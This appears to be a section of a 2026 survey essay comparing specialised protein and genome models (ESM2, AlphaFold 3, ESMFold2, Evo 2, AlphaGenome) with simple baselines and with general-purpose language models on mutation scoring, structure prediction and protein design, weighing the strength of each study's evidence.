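A protein language model can judge a mutation without any measurements of mutations. Hou, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Language Model Scaling on Protein Fitness Prediction*, describe the usual method. The researcher hides the position, has the model predict it, and compares two of the probabilities:

score = ln(probability of the mutant amino acid ÷ probability of the original one)

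In a made-up example, the original amino acid is leucine, and the model gives it a probability of 0.60. It gives 0.12 to isoleucine, which is very similar, and 0.0006 to proline, which puts a kink in the chain. The score for isoleucine is ln(0.12 ÷ 0.60) = ln 0.2, or about −1.6. The score for proline is ln(0.0006 ÷ 0.60) = ln 0.001, or about −6.9. A score near zero suggests that the mutation makes little difference. By this measure, the change to isoleucine is fairly mild and the change to proline is probably harmful.

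The method takes little compute because one run of the model scores all 19 possible swaps at a position. A protein of 300 amino acids therefore takes 300 runs. Comparing the probabilities of whole sequences by hiding each position of each mutant in turn would take about 1.7 million runs.

The main test of such scores is ProteinGym, a collection of 217 experiments. In each one, a laboratory made many variants of a protein and measured a property such as how stable they were, how well they bound to another molecule, or how fast cells carrying them grew. The benchmark compares the model's ranking of the variants with the laboratory's using a rank correlation, where 1 means the two orders are identical and 0 means they are unrelated.

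### From a sequence to atomic coordinates

Structure predictors have far fewer examples to learn from. Yoo's slides mention about 200,000 measured structures in the public archive, compared with about 50 million sequences in ESM2's training data. DeepMind's AlphaFold 3, from 2024, and most of its successors work in roughly the same way:

1. The software searches sequence databases for relatives of the protein and lines them up position by position. Biologists call the result a multiple sequence alignment.
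2. A network uses the alignment to fill in a table with an entry for every pair of amino acids, which is 90,000 entries for a protein of 300. The entries hold information about how the two amino acids lie relative to each other.
3. A second network starts with the atoms in random positions and moves them a little at a time, guided by the table, until they form a plausible molecule. This is the diffusion method that many robot policies use for movements.
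4. The model estimates how reliable its answer is. Researchers can repeat the third step from new random positions and keep the structure with the highest estimate.

AlphaFold 2's third step instead used eight network blocks to compute the coordinates directly, as *Balancing speed and precision in protein folding* describes. AlphaFold 3 also predicts how a protein fits together with DNA, RNA, ions and small molecules such as drugs.

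Biohub's ESMFold2, from May 2026, can skip the alignment and get its evolutionary information from ESMC instead. Neurohive's *ESM Cambrian* reports results for antibodies attached to their targets, which are hard to predict and matter for medicine. ESMFold2 predicted an acceptable arrangement for 50% of them without alignments, about level with AlphaFold 3's 47% with alignments, given an uncertainty of two percentage points in each figure. With alignments, ESMFold2 reached 53%. Latent Space's *ESM* points out that antibodies suit prediction without alignments because they mutate so fast that alignments reveal little about them. It also notes that ESMFold2's training data includes structures predicted by AlphaFold 2, so the model still depends indirectly on alignments.

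Biohub (2026) also reports laboratory tests of proteins that researchers designed with ESMFold2 to attach to five targets important in cancer and immunology. Between 36% and 88% of the compact designs attached, depending on the target, as did 15% to 29% of the designs based on antibodies. These are strong results for new proteins, but attaching to a target is only an early step towards a drug.

No single structure model was clearly the best in late 2026, because the leading ones reported results on different tests. Isomorphic Labs, a drug-design company that grew out of DeepMind, announced in February that its IsoDDE system had more than doubled AlphaFold 3's accuracy on a benchmark of proteins with unfamiliar drug-like molecules. In November, EnsembleFold, from Nankai University and the supercomputing centre in Tianjin, won several first places in the biennial CASP contest. According to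 新华网's *我国科研团队夺得蛋白质结构预测国际赛事多项第一* (2026), EnsembleFold runs several prediction engines side by side and picks the best of their structures. Its success suggests that the engines still make different mistakes.

Most of these models predict one fixed shape for a protein, but proteins move. BioEmu2 (Noé, 2026) also predicts how often a protein takes each of its shapes and how it changes between them. Its errors in free energy, which determines those frequencies, are close to 1 kilocalorie per mole. At room temperature, an error of that size makes one shape look about five times too common or too rare relative to another. BioEmu2 is therefore accurate enough to identify a protein's main shapes, but not to make fine comparisons between them.

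### Two ways to read DNA

Evo 2, from the Arc Institute and its partners, learns from genomes much as a chatbot learns from text, by predicting the next letter of DNA from up to a million letters before it. To judge a variant, a researcher compares the probability the model assigns to the sequence with and without the change. This shows how unusual the change would be in nature, but not what it would do in a particular cell type, such as a liver cell.

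DeepMind's AlphaGenome addresses that second question. It also takes in up to a million letters, but it predicts the results of laboratory experiments, such as how active a gene is or which stretches of DNA are accessible in a particular cell type. To judge a variant, a researcher runs the model on the sequence with and without it and compares the predicted measurements. AlphaGenome learned from labelled experiments on human and mouse cells, so unlike Evo 2, it can't benefit from the raw genomes of thousands of other species.

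### Combining kinds of biological data

In biology, the argument for joint training is that a model might learn more about proteins if it also trained on their structures, their functions or the DNA of many species.

Training on sequences clearly helps models predict structures. Yoo reports that ESMFold2's accuracy improved steadily as the developers used more computation to train ESMC, which learned from sequences alone. This comparison is close to a direct test because it sets better and worse versions of the same language model against each other. The result also fits the formula for transfer from text to code, since measured structures are scarce.

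The benefit in the other direction is smaller and harder to measure. ESM3's developers train it on sequences, structures and descriptions of function together, hiding parts of all three. Hou and colleagues examined the 10% of positions where each model was most confident about the original amino acid. If a model is good, most of the 19 possible swaps at these positions should do harm.

| Model | What it learns from | Harmful swaps at its most confident positions |
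|---|---|---|
| ESM2, 15 billion parameters | Sequences | 9.0 of 19 |
| ESM3, 1.4 billion parameters | Sequences, structures and functions | 9.9 of 19 |
| MSA-Transformer | Millions of alignments | 11.7 of 19 |
| EVE | One protein's relatives | 12.8 of 19 |

ESM3 did better than an ESM2 model ten times its size, but the two also differ in design and training data, so structure may not be the reason. Structural information helped particularly with mutations that affect stability, which makes sense because stability depends on how tightly the atoms pack. EVE did best of the four, though it is a small network that researchers train separately for each protein. Training on a protein's close relatives was more useful here than training broadly on all proteins.

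The variety of training data mattered more than the amount in a comparison of two genome models from the Nucleotide Transformer family. Both have 2.5 billion parameters, and they differ mainly in their training data. One learned from 20.5 trillion letters of DNA from thousands of human genomes, and the other from 174 billion letters from many species. *Specialized Foundation Models Struggle to Beat Supervised Baselines* (Xu, Gupta and colleagues, 2024) reports average scores of 0.656 for the human model and 0.697 for the multi-species model on 18 tasks, such as finding the switches that turn genes on. Human genomes are almost identical, so most of the human model's extra data was repetition.

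Evo 2 was trained on DNA from many species, but it has ranked near the bottom of the ProteinGym benchmark, below far smaller models trained on proteins. Its broader training is useful elsewhere, because it can also score changes in the large part of the genome that does not code for proteins.

Several models from late 2026 combine more kinds of data without an obvious loss. BioEmu2 predicts structures about as accurately as the top models with public weights, even though it also had to learn about motion. In *An open structure-guided RNA foundation model for generalizable prediction*, Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a model on 21 million RNA sequences and their folding patterns, and it came close to AlphaFold 3's accuracy on three benchmarks of RNA shape. The start-up SimpleX goes furthest with Tetra-1, which alternates between reasoning in words and generating protein structures. 机器之心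 reports that Tetra-1 beat AlphaFold 3 and IsoDDE on unfamiliar structures in public tests. Neither the RNA model's results nor Tetra-1's show how much combining data helped, because that would require a comparison with the same model trained on only one kind of data.

### Why larger protein models stopped improving

Hou and colleagues show that, in three separate families of protein models, performance at scoring mutations rises with model size and then falls. Developers had expected larger protein models to do better, as larger language models usually do.

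| Family | Sizes that did better on mutations | Larger sizes that did worse |
|---|---|---|
| ESM2 | 650 million parameters | 3 and 15 billion |
| xTrimoPGLM | 3 billion | 10 and 100 billion |
| ProGen3 | 1 and 3 billion | 10 and 46 billion |

Their explanation comes from the scoring formula. A larger model is better at the training task, so it gives the true amino acid a higher probability. Suppose it gives 0.999 at every position (again a made-up figure). The other 19 amino acids share the remaining 0.001, so a typical swap scores about −9.9 everywhere, and the scores no longer separate sensitive positions from tolerant ones. At the other extreme, a model that has learned nothing gives all 20 amino acids a probability of 0.05, so every swap scores zero. Hou and colleagues found that models did best on proteins where they typically gave the true amino acid a probability of about 0.3.

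For example, a mid-sized ESM2 model predicted the effects of mutations in PTEN, a tumour-suppressing protein, better than the smallest and largest versions did. In laboratory tests, about a fifth of PTEN mutations were harmful. The smallest model, with 8 million parameters, gave most mutations scores near zero, and the largest gave most of them strongly negative scores, which predict harm. Both models' scores had rank correlations below 0.3 with the measurements. The mid-sized model, with 150 million parameters, reached 0.55 for the effect on cell growth and 0.46 for stability.

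This limit comes as much from how large models are used as from what they have learned. Larger models tend to do better when researchers fine-tune them on measured mutations, because the prediction then no longer depends on the ratio of two probabilities. They also do better on viral proteins, which are so rare in the training data that even the biggest models are not yet overconfident about them. *From Words to Amino Acids* (2026) found a related pattern in versions of ESM2 with 650 million parameters or more, where the middle layers already predicted mutations well and the later layers added little.

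More data has not produced steady gains either. *Scaling and Data Saturation in Protein Language Models* (2025) tested models trained on snapshots of a public sequence database from 2011 to 2024. Scores on ProteinGym did not improve predictably as the database grew, though they should have if protein data behaved like text. The paper concludes that the field hasn't yet reached the point where more data stops helping. That may be right, but there would also be no clear trend if new sequences contained little information about mutations. *Protein Language Models* raises this possibility, pointing out that scaling can only help if the databases accurately represent which proteins work well.

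Biohub replies that earlier models had too little data. ESMC learned from 2.8 billion sequences, about 56 times as many as ESM2, and its largest version has 6 billion parameters. At predicting which amino acids touch, the 300-million-parameter version roughly matches the 650-million-parameter ESM2 model, and the 6-billion version beats every ESM2 model by a wide margin, with no sign of diminishing returns. But Biohub didn't measure this on mutations. Hou and colleagues also tested ESMC and found the same rise and fall with its confidence. So scale helps a model learn about structure, but that doesn't automatically improve its mutation scores.

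*ProtLingo* (2026) partly contradicts the picture of decline, because the larger models it tested generally scored highest on mutations. Its own small model came first only on efficiency, which the paper defines as the ProteinGym score divided by the number of active parameters. That measure strongly favours small models. A model with half the score of another and a tenth of its active parameters would count as five times as efficient, even if its predictions were too poor to use.

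An average score can also hide a model's strengths and weaknesses. Alex Carlin objects that ProteinGym combines very different measurements, including some where the model is given no information about what the protein is supposed to bind. A model that is excellent on stability and poor on binding could have the same average as one that is mediocre on both, though a laboratory interested only in stability would prefer the first.

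The large models look worse when compared with a very simple method. Hou and colleagues lined up each protein's relatives, counted how often each amino acid appears at each position, and used these frequencies in place of a model's probabilities. This method uses no neural network and ignores all links between positions, but its rank correlation with the measurements averaged about 0.36. The best ESM2 model scores about 0.41 on ProteinGym's own leaderboard, which covers a slightly different set of mutations. Counting therefore achieves most of what ESM2 does on this task, at least for proteins with enough known relatives.

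### Ordinary models that match foundation models

In a study presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2025, Xu and colleagues tested whether the same is true in other specialised fields. They compared about 30 foundation models with ordinary supervised models on more than 50 tasks in genomics, satellite imaging and time series (forecasting quantities such as electricity use). Each supervised model learned only from the labelled examples for one task, with no pretraining.

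For genomics and satellite images, the researchers used convolutional networks, which long predate current foundation models. These networks slide small filters along the data to detect local patterns. A program chose the width of each filter and the spacing between the points it reads, then tuned the training settings and trained the network on the task. The researchers made sure the whole process did not use much more computation than fine-tuning a foundation model. The table shows part of the genomics results, averaged over the 18 tasks.

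| Model | Parameters | DNA letters in pretraining | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tuned convolutional network | Up to 10.5 million | None | 0.761 |
| Caduceus-PH | 1.9 million | 35 billion | 0.725 |
| Nucleotide Transformer, many species | 500 million | 174 billion | 0.700 |
| Nucleotide Transformer, many species | 2.5 billion | 174 billion | 0.697 |
| Standard convolutional network, untuned design | 2 million | None | 0.694 |
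| Nucleotide Transformer, human genomes | 2.5 billion | 20.5 trillion | 0.656 |

Much of the tuned network's lead comes from one group of tasks, which concern chemical marks on the proteins that DNA wraps around. But even a standard network with 2 million parameters nearly matched a foundation model more than a thousand times its size.

In satellite imaging, the tuned network scored 77.9 and the best foundation model 78.8. In forecasting, Xu and colleagues used linear autoregression, a method about a century old that predicts the next value as a weighted sum of earlier ones. With at most 513 parameters, it had an average error of 0.551. MOMENT, a foundation model with 385 million parameters, had an error of 0.550, and the best model in the comparison had 0.538. Earlier studies had dismissed similar methods after testing them with only about five earlier values, while Xu and colleagues used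 up to 512.

They blame weak comparisons for the field's high opinion of its foundation models, since many papers compared new ones only with each other. Their own comparison is not perfectly even either. For genomics, they took the foundation models' scores from an earlier publication but tuned their own networks carefully. For satellite images, they fine-tuned the foundation models themselves and got lower scores than the original papers reported on older benchmarks, so a more skilful user might get better results from those models.

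Scarce labels did not consistently favour pretraining when Xu and colleagues removed 80% of the training examples. In genomics, two foundation models then beat the supervised network, which none had done with all the examples. In satellite imaging and forecasting, only one foundation model beat the simple method, whereas several had done so with all the examples. The study did not cover genomics tasks with no labels at all, where a researcher can still score a variant with Evo 2 but cannot train a convolutional network. It also left out exploratory research, such as searching a model's internal signals for unknown patterns.

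Newer models have changed the evidence mainly for protein structure. Latent Space presents ESMFold2 as evidence that a plain language model with enough varied data can beat systems built around biological insight, and ESMFold2's results on antibodies support that claim. No simple method comes close to ESMFold2 or AlphaFold 3 at placing the atoms of a large complex. In genomics, the newer evidence is more mixed. AlphaGenome is far larger than the networks that Xu and colleagues trained, but it too learns from labelled measurements rather than from raw sequences. Its success supports large-scale training but doesn't show that pretraining on unlabelled DNA is worthwhile.

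### Displacement from below and from above

These results suggest that much simpler methods, as well as general-purpose models, can replace specialised models, a possibility that the dispute over absorption tends to leave out. A laboratory that has measured a few thousand variants of its own enzyme may need neither GPT-6 Astra nor ESM2, because a small network trained on those measurements may do as well as a protein language model. A laboratory with no measurements can count amino acids in an alignment instead.

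General-purpose models have also begun to compete with specialised ones. Tu (2026), in *Claude was trained on protein sequences at scale*, found that Claude Fable 5.2 beats open protein language models at predicting the next amino acid. Specialised models are most vulnerable where they already only narrowly outperform simple methods, as in ranking mutations and labelling stretches of DNA. They are safer in structure prediction, where general-purpose models still rely on them. Wilke (2026), in *Anthropic has not solved the peptide-binder design problem*, attributes Claude's success at designing proteins that attach to a target mainly to its use of ESMFold2 to choose among the candidates.

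The two pressures can also combine. Xu and colleagues needed a specially built program to find good convolutional networks, but that kind of search is routine work for a coding agent. Agents already train and test small robot policies without help. If an agent trained and tested small networks on a laboratory's own measurements, one of those networks could replace a specialised foundation model, even if the general-purpose model behind the agent knew little about proteins.

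## General-purpose models on biological tasks

General-purpose models now do some biological work that used to need a protein or genome model. Some reason about a sequence without tools, as they would about any other text. Developers have trained others on sequences or cell measurements as well as ordinary text. Many also call specialised biology models as tools, and a laboratory that uses them this way still needs the specialised model.

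### Reasoning from a sequence alone

The closest thing to a direct comparison between general-purpose and specialised models is in ranking mutations. In summer 2026, Arora, Chen and colleagues tested thirteen general-purpose models on a benchmark called PG-LLM, which has 276 tasks, 217 from ProteinGym and 59 from recently published studies. They gave the models a protein's sequence, a description of the laboratory experiment and a list of variants to rank, but no tools, alignments or structures. The best general-purpose model beat most specialised predictors that use only the sequence, but not the leading specialised predictor, according to *General-purpose language models are neurosymbolic reasoners able to annotate proteins from sequence* (Mungall and Joachimiak, 2026).

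The general-purpose models could use a description of the experiment, which ESM2 can't. If the laboratory measured binding, for instance, they can use that fact to give more weight to positions on the protein's surface. This helps users, but it means the result doesn't show that general-purpose models have learned as much from sequences as ESM2 has. The benchmark predates GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2, so today's best models may do better. GPT-6.2, for example, clearly beat GPT-5.6 on OpenAI's own test of ranking mutations by stability.

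Mungall and Joachimiak, who work at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, ran their own tests in November 2026. They did not run any specialised tool for comparison, but they checked carefully whether the models were using the sequence itself. Their main test concerned enzymes, proteins that speed up chemical reactions. Most enzymes depend on a few catalytic amino acids, and changing one usually stops the enzyme working, even though the rest of the protein looks the same. A model that only recognises the enzyme's family will miss the change. The test worked as follows:

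1. The researchers took 38 enzymes that a curated database lists as active.
2. They changed one catalytic amino acid in each enzyme. Many of the enzymes had two such positions to change, which gave 58 mutants.
3. For each mutant they made a decoy, with the same kind of change in the same protein at a position with no known function.
4. They asked the model whether each version was active.

| Model | Originals called active | Catalytic mutants called active | Decoys called active |
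|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 38 of 38 | 3 of 58 | 58 of 58 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 37 of 38 | 8 of 58 | 58 of 58 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, low effort | 34 of 38 | 45 of 58 | 50 of 58 |

The two newer models almost always changed their answer when the mutation was at a catalytic position, and never called a decoy inactive. Nobody measured whether the mutants were inactive, so the table shows that the models respond to the right positions, not that their answers are correct. Opus 4.6, an earlier model, barely distinguished mutants from decoys. Giving it more time to reason helped a lot with one kind of mutation. Of 20 kinases (enzymes that attach phosphate groups to other molecules) with a changed catalytic aspartate, it called 18 active at low effort and 2 at high effort. But even at high effort it called 31 of the 40 other mutants active. With both models at high effort, Opus 4.6 identified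 the changed position in 21 of 60 mutants and Fable in 57, although Opus 4.6 used nearly eight times as many reasoning tokens.

The newer models seem to have found a mistake in UniProt, the main public database of proteins. UniProt lists position 9 of the bacterial enzyme YrfG as catalytic, which curators inferred from similar proteins. Fable, Opus 5.5 and Google's Gemini 4 Neon all chose position 16. Mungall and Joachimiak then aligned the enzyme with its relatives, and all seven relatives with experimental evidence supported position 16.

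What the models have learned from the literature can also lead to wrong answers. In a mutated kinase from the parasite *Toxoplasma*, Fable identified the loss of a lysine the enzyme normally needs, but suggested that a nearby lysine would take over and wrongly classified the enzyme as active. One known kinase does work with a displaced lysine, but Fable had no evidence that this one could. It gave wrong answers like this as confidently as its correct ones.

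### Predicting structure without a structure model

Mungall and Joachimiak also tested the models on 12 proteins whose structures became public from August 2026 and which had no close relative in the structure archive before June. The models had to identify which parts of the chain form helices and strands, the two main local shapes in proteins. They also had to list 20 pairs of amino acids that are far apart in the sequence but touch in the folded protein.

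| Model | Local shape correct | Listed pairs that really touch |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 76% | 37% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 73% | 19% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 69% | 28% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 54% | 8% |
| Guessing | 57% | 2% |

Opus 4.6 did slightly worse than guessing on local shape, but the three newer models scored well above chance on both measures. The task is still much easier than predicting a full structure. AlphaFold 3 and ESMFold2 give a position for every atom, while Fable got about seven pairs right out of 20. Fable placed 18 of 19 pairs correctly for a kinase but none of 19 for NosH, an unusual enzyme made almost entirely of helices, and it assigned NosH to the wrong enzyme family. Most of the models' correct answers about function were for members of large, well-studied families, so they may have been recalling what a typical member looks like instead of working out how the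 new protein folds.

There seems to be no published test that compares current general-purpose models with a leading structure model on the same new proteins, and no equivalent test for DNA. *GenomeQA* (2026) compares six general-purpose models, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro, on questions about raw sequences, but it can't show whether any of them could replace specialised models such as Evo 2 or AlphaGenome. Any claim that general-purpose models have caught up in biology therefore rests mainly on results for mutations and protein design, where specialised models usually help.

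Calling Claude's results "unaided" may also be too generous. Tu and Leo Chen found that Fable rivals protein language models at predicting the next amino acid, while the models they tested from other companies showed little or no ability to do this. This difference would be hard to explain if Fable had learned about proteins only from papers. When Mungall and Joachimiak repeated part of the test, Fable predicted 41% of amino acids correctly in real sequences and 12% in shuffled ones. The advantage was clear, though smaller than in the original report, where Fable scored 59% on the same questions.

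Gemini 4 Neon's results complicate this explanation. The model showed no advantage on real sequences, at least at low effort, yet it identified most of the catalytic mutations and predicted contacts far better than chance. Models may therefore learn some protein skills from text about enzyme families, without detailed knowledge of sequences, but they probably need training on sequences for others, such as continuing the sequence of an obscure protein.

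### Adding sequences to a general-purpose model's training

Shanghai AI Laboratory's Intern-S1-Pro is a language model with 1 trillion parameters, of which it uses 22 billion for each token. The paper *Intern-S1-Pro* (2026) compares the model with one labelled Biology-Instruction on 21 tasks involving DNA, RNA and proteins. Both models learned from the same underlying biological data.

| Task | Biology-Instruction | Intern-S1-Pro |
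|---|---|---|
| Protein fluorescence | 2.57 | 78.14 |
| Enzyme function | 19.79 | 72.70 |
| Matching antibodies to their targets | 10.26 | 44.76 |
| Protein stability | 60.25 | 60.82 |
| RNA–protein interaction | 74.26 | 58.51 |
| Identifying RNA families | 63.09 | 34.50 |
| Average of all 21 tasks | 39.24 | 52.45 |

Intern-S1-Pro did better on 17 tasks and worse on four, with an average lead of 13 points. Without the fluorescence and enzyme function tasks, which account for nearly half of its total advantage, its average lead falls to about 8 points.

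The developers conclude that a large general model can make better use of the same specialised data. They may be right, but they changed several things at once. Intern-S1-Pro is much larger, had far more general training, and learned from biological data that its developers had rewritten in more fluent language. They describe turning database entries into readable sentences, wording the same request in dozens of ways, and having a strong model add the reasoning that leads to an answer. The smaller model's score of 2.57 suggests that it hardly learned the fluorescence task, and repetitive or badly worded examples could cause that as easily as a lack of size.

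Two more models would help separate the causes. Training the small model on the rewritten data would show how much the wording matters, and training a trillion-parameter model on the biological data alone would show how much general knowledge matters. Without these models, the comparison is good evidence that the whole method works, but weak evidence that learning from text transfers to biology.

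The comparison is also between two language models, so it doesn't show that Intern-S1-Pro could replace ESM2. In TAPE, a 2019 benchmark, a protein model with 38 million parameters reached a rank correlation of 0.68 on a fluorescence task. If Intern-S1-Pro's 78.14 is the same kind of measure multiplied by 100, it is only moderately better than the much smaller specialist's score, though the two tests may have used different variants.

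The result is stronger evidence that one model can learn biology without losing its breadth. On the same biological tasks, GPT-5.2 scored 10.2 and Gemini 3 Pro 12.0, though neither had Intern-S1-Pro's training on questions of this kind. On MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge and reasoning, Intern-S1-Pro scored 86.6, against 85.9 for GPT-5.2 and 83.5 for its own predecessor. Calpha, by contrast, lost seven points of general knowledge when it learned to output protein structures. Intern-S1-Pro's developers reduced the conflict between scientific and general data by giving each kind different standing instructions during training, so that the model could distinguish them.

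Biological training does not make up for a weak base model. *The limits of bio-molecular modeling with large language models* (2026) ranked 13 language models on 26 tasks with molecules and proteins. NatureLM-8x7B, a model trained for the natural sciences, was generally below average, while the general-purpose DeepSeek-V3.1 came second overall. *Tool-Augmented On-Policy Distillation for LLM Domain Adaptation in Sequence-Based Omics Tasks* (2026) suggests a possible reason, which is that training a model to turn a long sequence straight into a short answer encourages it to memorise the pairing without learning the biology that connects them.

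Even language models built to reason about proteins have difficulty with unusual ones. The Arc Institute's *BioReason-Pro* describes a model that explains in writing what a protein does, and reports that 27 molecular biologists preferred its predictions to curated UniProt entries 79% of the time. The biologists were colleagues of the developers, which makes the figure less reliable, although an Arc laboratory that tested the model separately reached similar conclusions. The model performs worse when it has no similar protein to refer to, and the developers think this is because more than 95% of the proteins it learned from have ordinary designs.

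### Cells written as sentences

In 2025, Google and Yale University released Cell2Sentence-Scale, a family of language models trained on data about gene activity in single cells. They built the largest version, with 27 billion parameters, from Google's open language model Gemma 2. A laboratory can measure the activity of thousands of genes in a single cell. The developers list the names of the cell's active genes from most to least active, and train the model on these "cell sentences" along with biological text.

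With this method, a language model can use its general knowledge. Papers about the immune system often mention the gene CD3E together with T cells, so the model already associates the two when CD3E appears near the top of a list. The letters of a protein sequence have no such connection to English. The method loses some information, because a ranked list doesn't show how much more active one gene is than the next.

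The developers compared Cell2Sentence-Scale with specialised cell models, such as scGPT, and with general-purpose chat models. They also used it to search more than 4,000 drugs for one that would make tumour cells more visible to the immune system, but only where a weak immune signal was already present. The model predicted that silmitasertib would do this. In laboratory tests on human cells, the drug and a low dose of the signalling protein interferon together increased the relevant marker by about 50%. This is a useful discovery, but one confirmed prediction doesn't show how often the model is right, or whether a specialised cell model would have found the same drug.

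### What GPT-Rosalind adds

In its launch announcement for GPT-Rosalind, OpenAI doesn't name the underlying model or say whether training included raw sequences. OpenAI has mostly compared GPT-Rosalind with its own general-purpose models. The first row of the table, from The Decoder's *OpenAI launches GPT-Rosalind, a reasoning model built for life sciences research*, is for the original version, and the other rows are for OpenAI's summer update.

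| Test | GPT-Rosalind | General-purpose model |
|---|---|---|
| Analysing biological data (BixBench) | 75.1% | 73.2% (GPT-5.4) |
| Medicinal chemistry (MedChemBench) | 27.5% | 25.1% (GPT-5.5) |
| Long genomics analyses (GeneBench) | 21.6% | 20.4% (GPT-5.5) |
| Predicting results of laboratory work (LabWorkBench) | 63.2% | 55.8% (GPT-5.5) |

Three of these gains are between one and three points, so a new general-purpose model could easily surpass them. The larger gain is in practical laboratory work, where OpenAI used private data that no model could have seen in training. GPT-Rosalind also used 31% fewer tokens on the genomics analyses, so it may be worth using even when its answers are barely better.

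OpenAI and the gene-therapy company Dyno Therapeutics also tested GPT-Rosalind on unpublished RNA sequences. The model had to predict what each sequence does and then generate new ones, and the companies compared its results with 57 earlier scores from human experts. Its best submission out of ten ranked above 95% of the experts' scores on prediction and about 84% on generation. Taking the best of ten overstates the model's performance relative to the experts if they had fewer tries. The model worked in OpenAI's coding app, Codex, where it could write and run programs, so the result does not show what it can do from the sequence alone. None of these tests compares GPT-Rosalind with a protein or genome model, so they can't show whether it has absorbed one.

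### Calling biology models as tools

Language models answer factual questions much better when they can look up the answers in a database. In 2023, researchers at the US National Institutes of Health built GeneGPT, which prompts a language model to query public gene databases. It averaged 0.83 on a set of genomics questions, while ChatGPT without database access averaged 0.12. The two systems used different language models, but that can't explain most of such a large gap. Questions such as where a gene lies on its chromosome have exact answers that are easy to look up but hard to remember. The gap therefore shows the value of databases rather than an agent's need for specialised models.

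BioReason makes a similar comparison for specialised models. Its language model became much better at spotting harmful DNA variants when it received a summary of the sequence from Evo 2, a specialised model that supplied information the language model could not get from the DNA letters. But the developers had also trained the language model to use that summary, so Evo 2 was more than an optional tool.

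Protein design gives the best laboratory evidence on agents. In Anthropic's *How Claude is accelerating protein design and analytical chemistry* (2026), Claude Mythos Preview and Opus 4.8 used open-source biology models to design proteins to bind to 15 targets, and succeeded for 14. Depending on the set-up, 22% to 35% of the designs bound, compared with 10% to 15% in a typical campaign.

People who run typical campaigns also use specialised models, so the difference estimates what Claude adds by choosing and combining the tools. It doesn't measure how much the tools help Claude. That estimate may also be too high, because the tools have improved. Wilke credits most of Claude's success to ESMFold2, and Biohub's own compact designs made with that model bound their targets even more often, though the targets were different.

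Adaptyv, one of the companies that measured Claude's designs, says the targets came from its earlier competitions, hackathons and public benchmark, so Claude's training data may have included successful designs for some of them. Copying alone can't explain Claude's results, since its tightest-binding design in one comparison bound about 11 times more strongly than a competition's winning entry.

OpenAI's GPT-6 models relied less on specialised tools because they designed the protein shapes themselves. In the first laboratory test, 11% of their designs attached to their targets. The difference between this rate and Claude's does not measure how much the missing tools would have helped, because the targets, general-purpose models and methods of choosing designs also differed.

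A fair test would run the same agent with and without its tools, on the same targets and with the same number of designs. It would also run the tools from a fixed script with no agent, to show how much the general-purpose model contributes. If the script did almost as well as the agent, most of the agent's performance would come from the specialised models. If the agent did almost as well without its tools, a laboratory could begin to drop them. No such test of protein design seems to have been published by early December 2026.

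### Why biology is different from robotics

Astra could control a robot arm without robot-specific fine-tuning, probably because it had already learned a lot about space from images and code. Photographs show how cups rest on tables, and the code for a 3D model gives the exact position of each part. Most of what a robot arm does depends on the same geometry, although force and timing are harder to learn from images and code.

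General-purpose training also teaches models some things about molecules. Textbooks explain that oily amino acids tend to gather inside a protein, away from water. Papers describe the short patterns of amino acids that mark a kinase's catalytic site, and Fable used these patterns in the enzyme tests. But photographs and ordinary programs don't show which of the 20 amino acids at a given position will keep a particular protein stable. Much of that information exists only in sequences and laboratory measurements.

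The division of work in the GPT-6 protein designs is roughly what this explanation predicts. The general-purpose models invented the proteins' overall shapes, which is largely a geometrical problem, by reasoning and writing code. Specialised models then chose amino acids that would fold into those shapes, a task that depends on detailed chemistry. This division may not last, since GPT-6.2's improvement on stability suggests that general-purpose models are getting better at the chemistry too. It is hard to tell whether that improvement came from better reasoning or from any sequence data in training, because OpenAI has not separated the two effects.

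Feedback also comes more slowly in protein design than in robotics. A robot's camera shows almost immediately that the gripper has missed, and Astra's results improved when its harness let it look more often. An agent designing a protein gets no experimental result until a laboratory makes and tests the molecule, which often takes weeks. A structure model such as ESMFold2 gives the agent earlier feedback by predicting whether a design will fold and attach. Unlike a camera, which records what happened, the model can be wrong. A design may pass because it exploits an error in the model, and the agent would not find out until the laboratory test.

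General-purpose models are likely to replace specialised ones sooner for scoring mutations than for predicting structures. Counting amino acids in an alignment achieves most of ESM2's performance at scoring mutations, and a coding agent can write a program to do the counting in minutes. Nobody has found a method as simple for predicting a large structure or folding a towel.

### Shirley Ho's polymathic model

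Ho (2026), in *Building an AI Polymath*, proposes a single model trained on measurements and simulations from across the natural sciences. Like Astra and Claude, such a model is a candidate to absorb specialised biology models. Ho is an astrophysicist who founded Polymathic AI, a research collaboration that builds models of this kind. She argues that language models learn patterns in scientific writing without a grounded understanding of the physical world, while models such as AlphaFold have deep knowledge of one field but are cut off from the others.

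Scientific instruments produce far too many formats for developers to design an input for each. Ho proposes sorting the data into a few basic forms, such as time series, images in one to three dimensions, and networks of connected points. Each form would have its own way of turning data into tokens. A language model would also tokenize a description of the instrument and how it collected the data, so that the polymathic model could learn to interpret the numbers.

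Such a model would be general across science but would start from very different data than Astra did. It might still be combined with language models, because Ho wants to integrate reasoning in language deeply with the scientific data. She says current methods of merging models can't do this when the models' designs are so different.

Ho's evidence of transfer comes from fluid dynamics. In small and some medium-sized tests, pretraining on simulations of biological fluids or oceans improved a model's performance on aerodynamics or astrophysics. Specialised airflow models did beat a joint model on their own data, but that was a different test. The joint model had to handle every dataset with the same weights, while Ho describes pretraining on one kind of flow and then fine-tuning on another, which lets the model specialise at the end.

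Fluids are also a favourable case, because water, air and the gas between stars obey closely related equations. Protein sequences record which mutations organisms survived, and no such equation connects them to ocean currents. The motion of atoms within a protein does follow physical laws, so simulations from chemistry and materials science would be more likely to help. Ho leaves the choice of fields open and proposes to measure which kinds of data are useful to combine before training the full model. If her approach works, a science model could absorb ESM2 and AlphaFold 3, and Astra could continue to call that science model as a tool.

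## Data, speed and cost

Even when a general-purpose model can do a specialised model's job, a company may keep the specialised model because it is faster, because it costs less to run, or because its maker has data that nobody else can get. Faster and cheaper computation would weaken the first two reasons but not the third.

### How long the robot can wait

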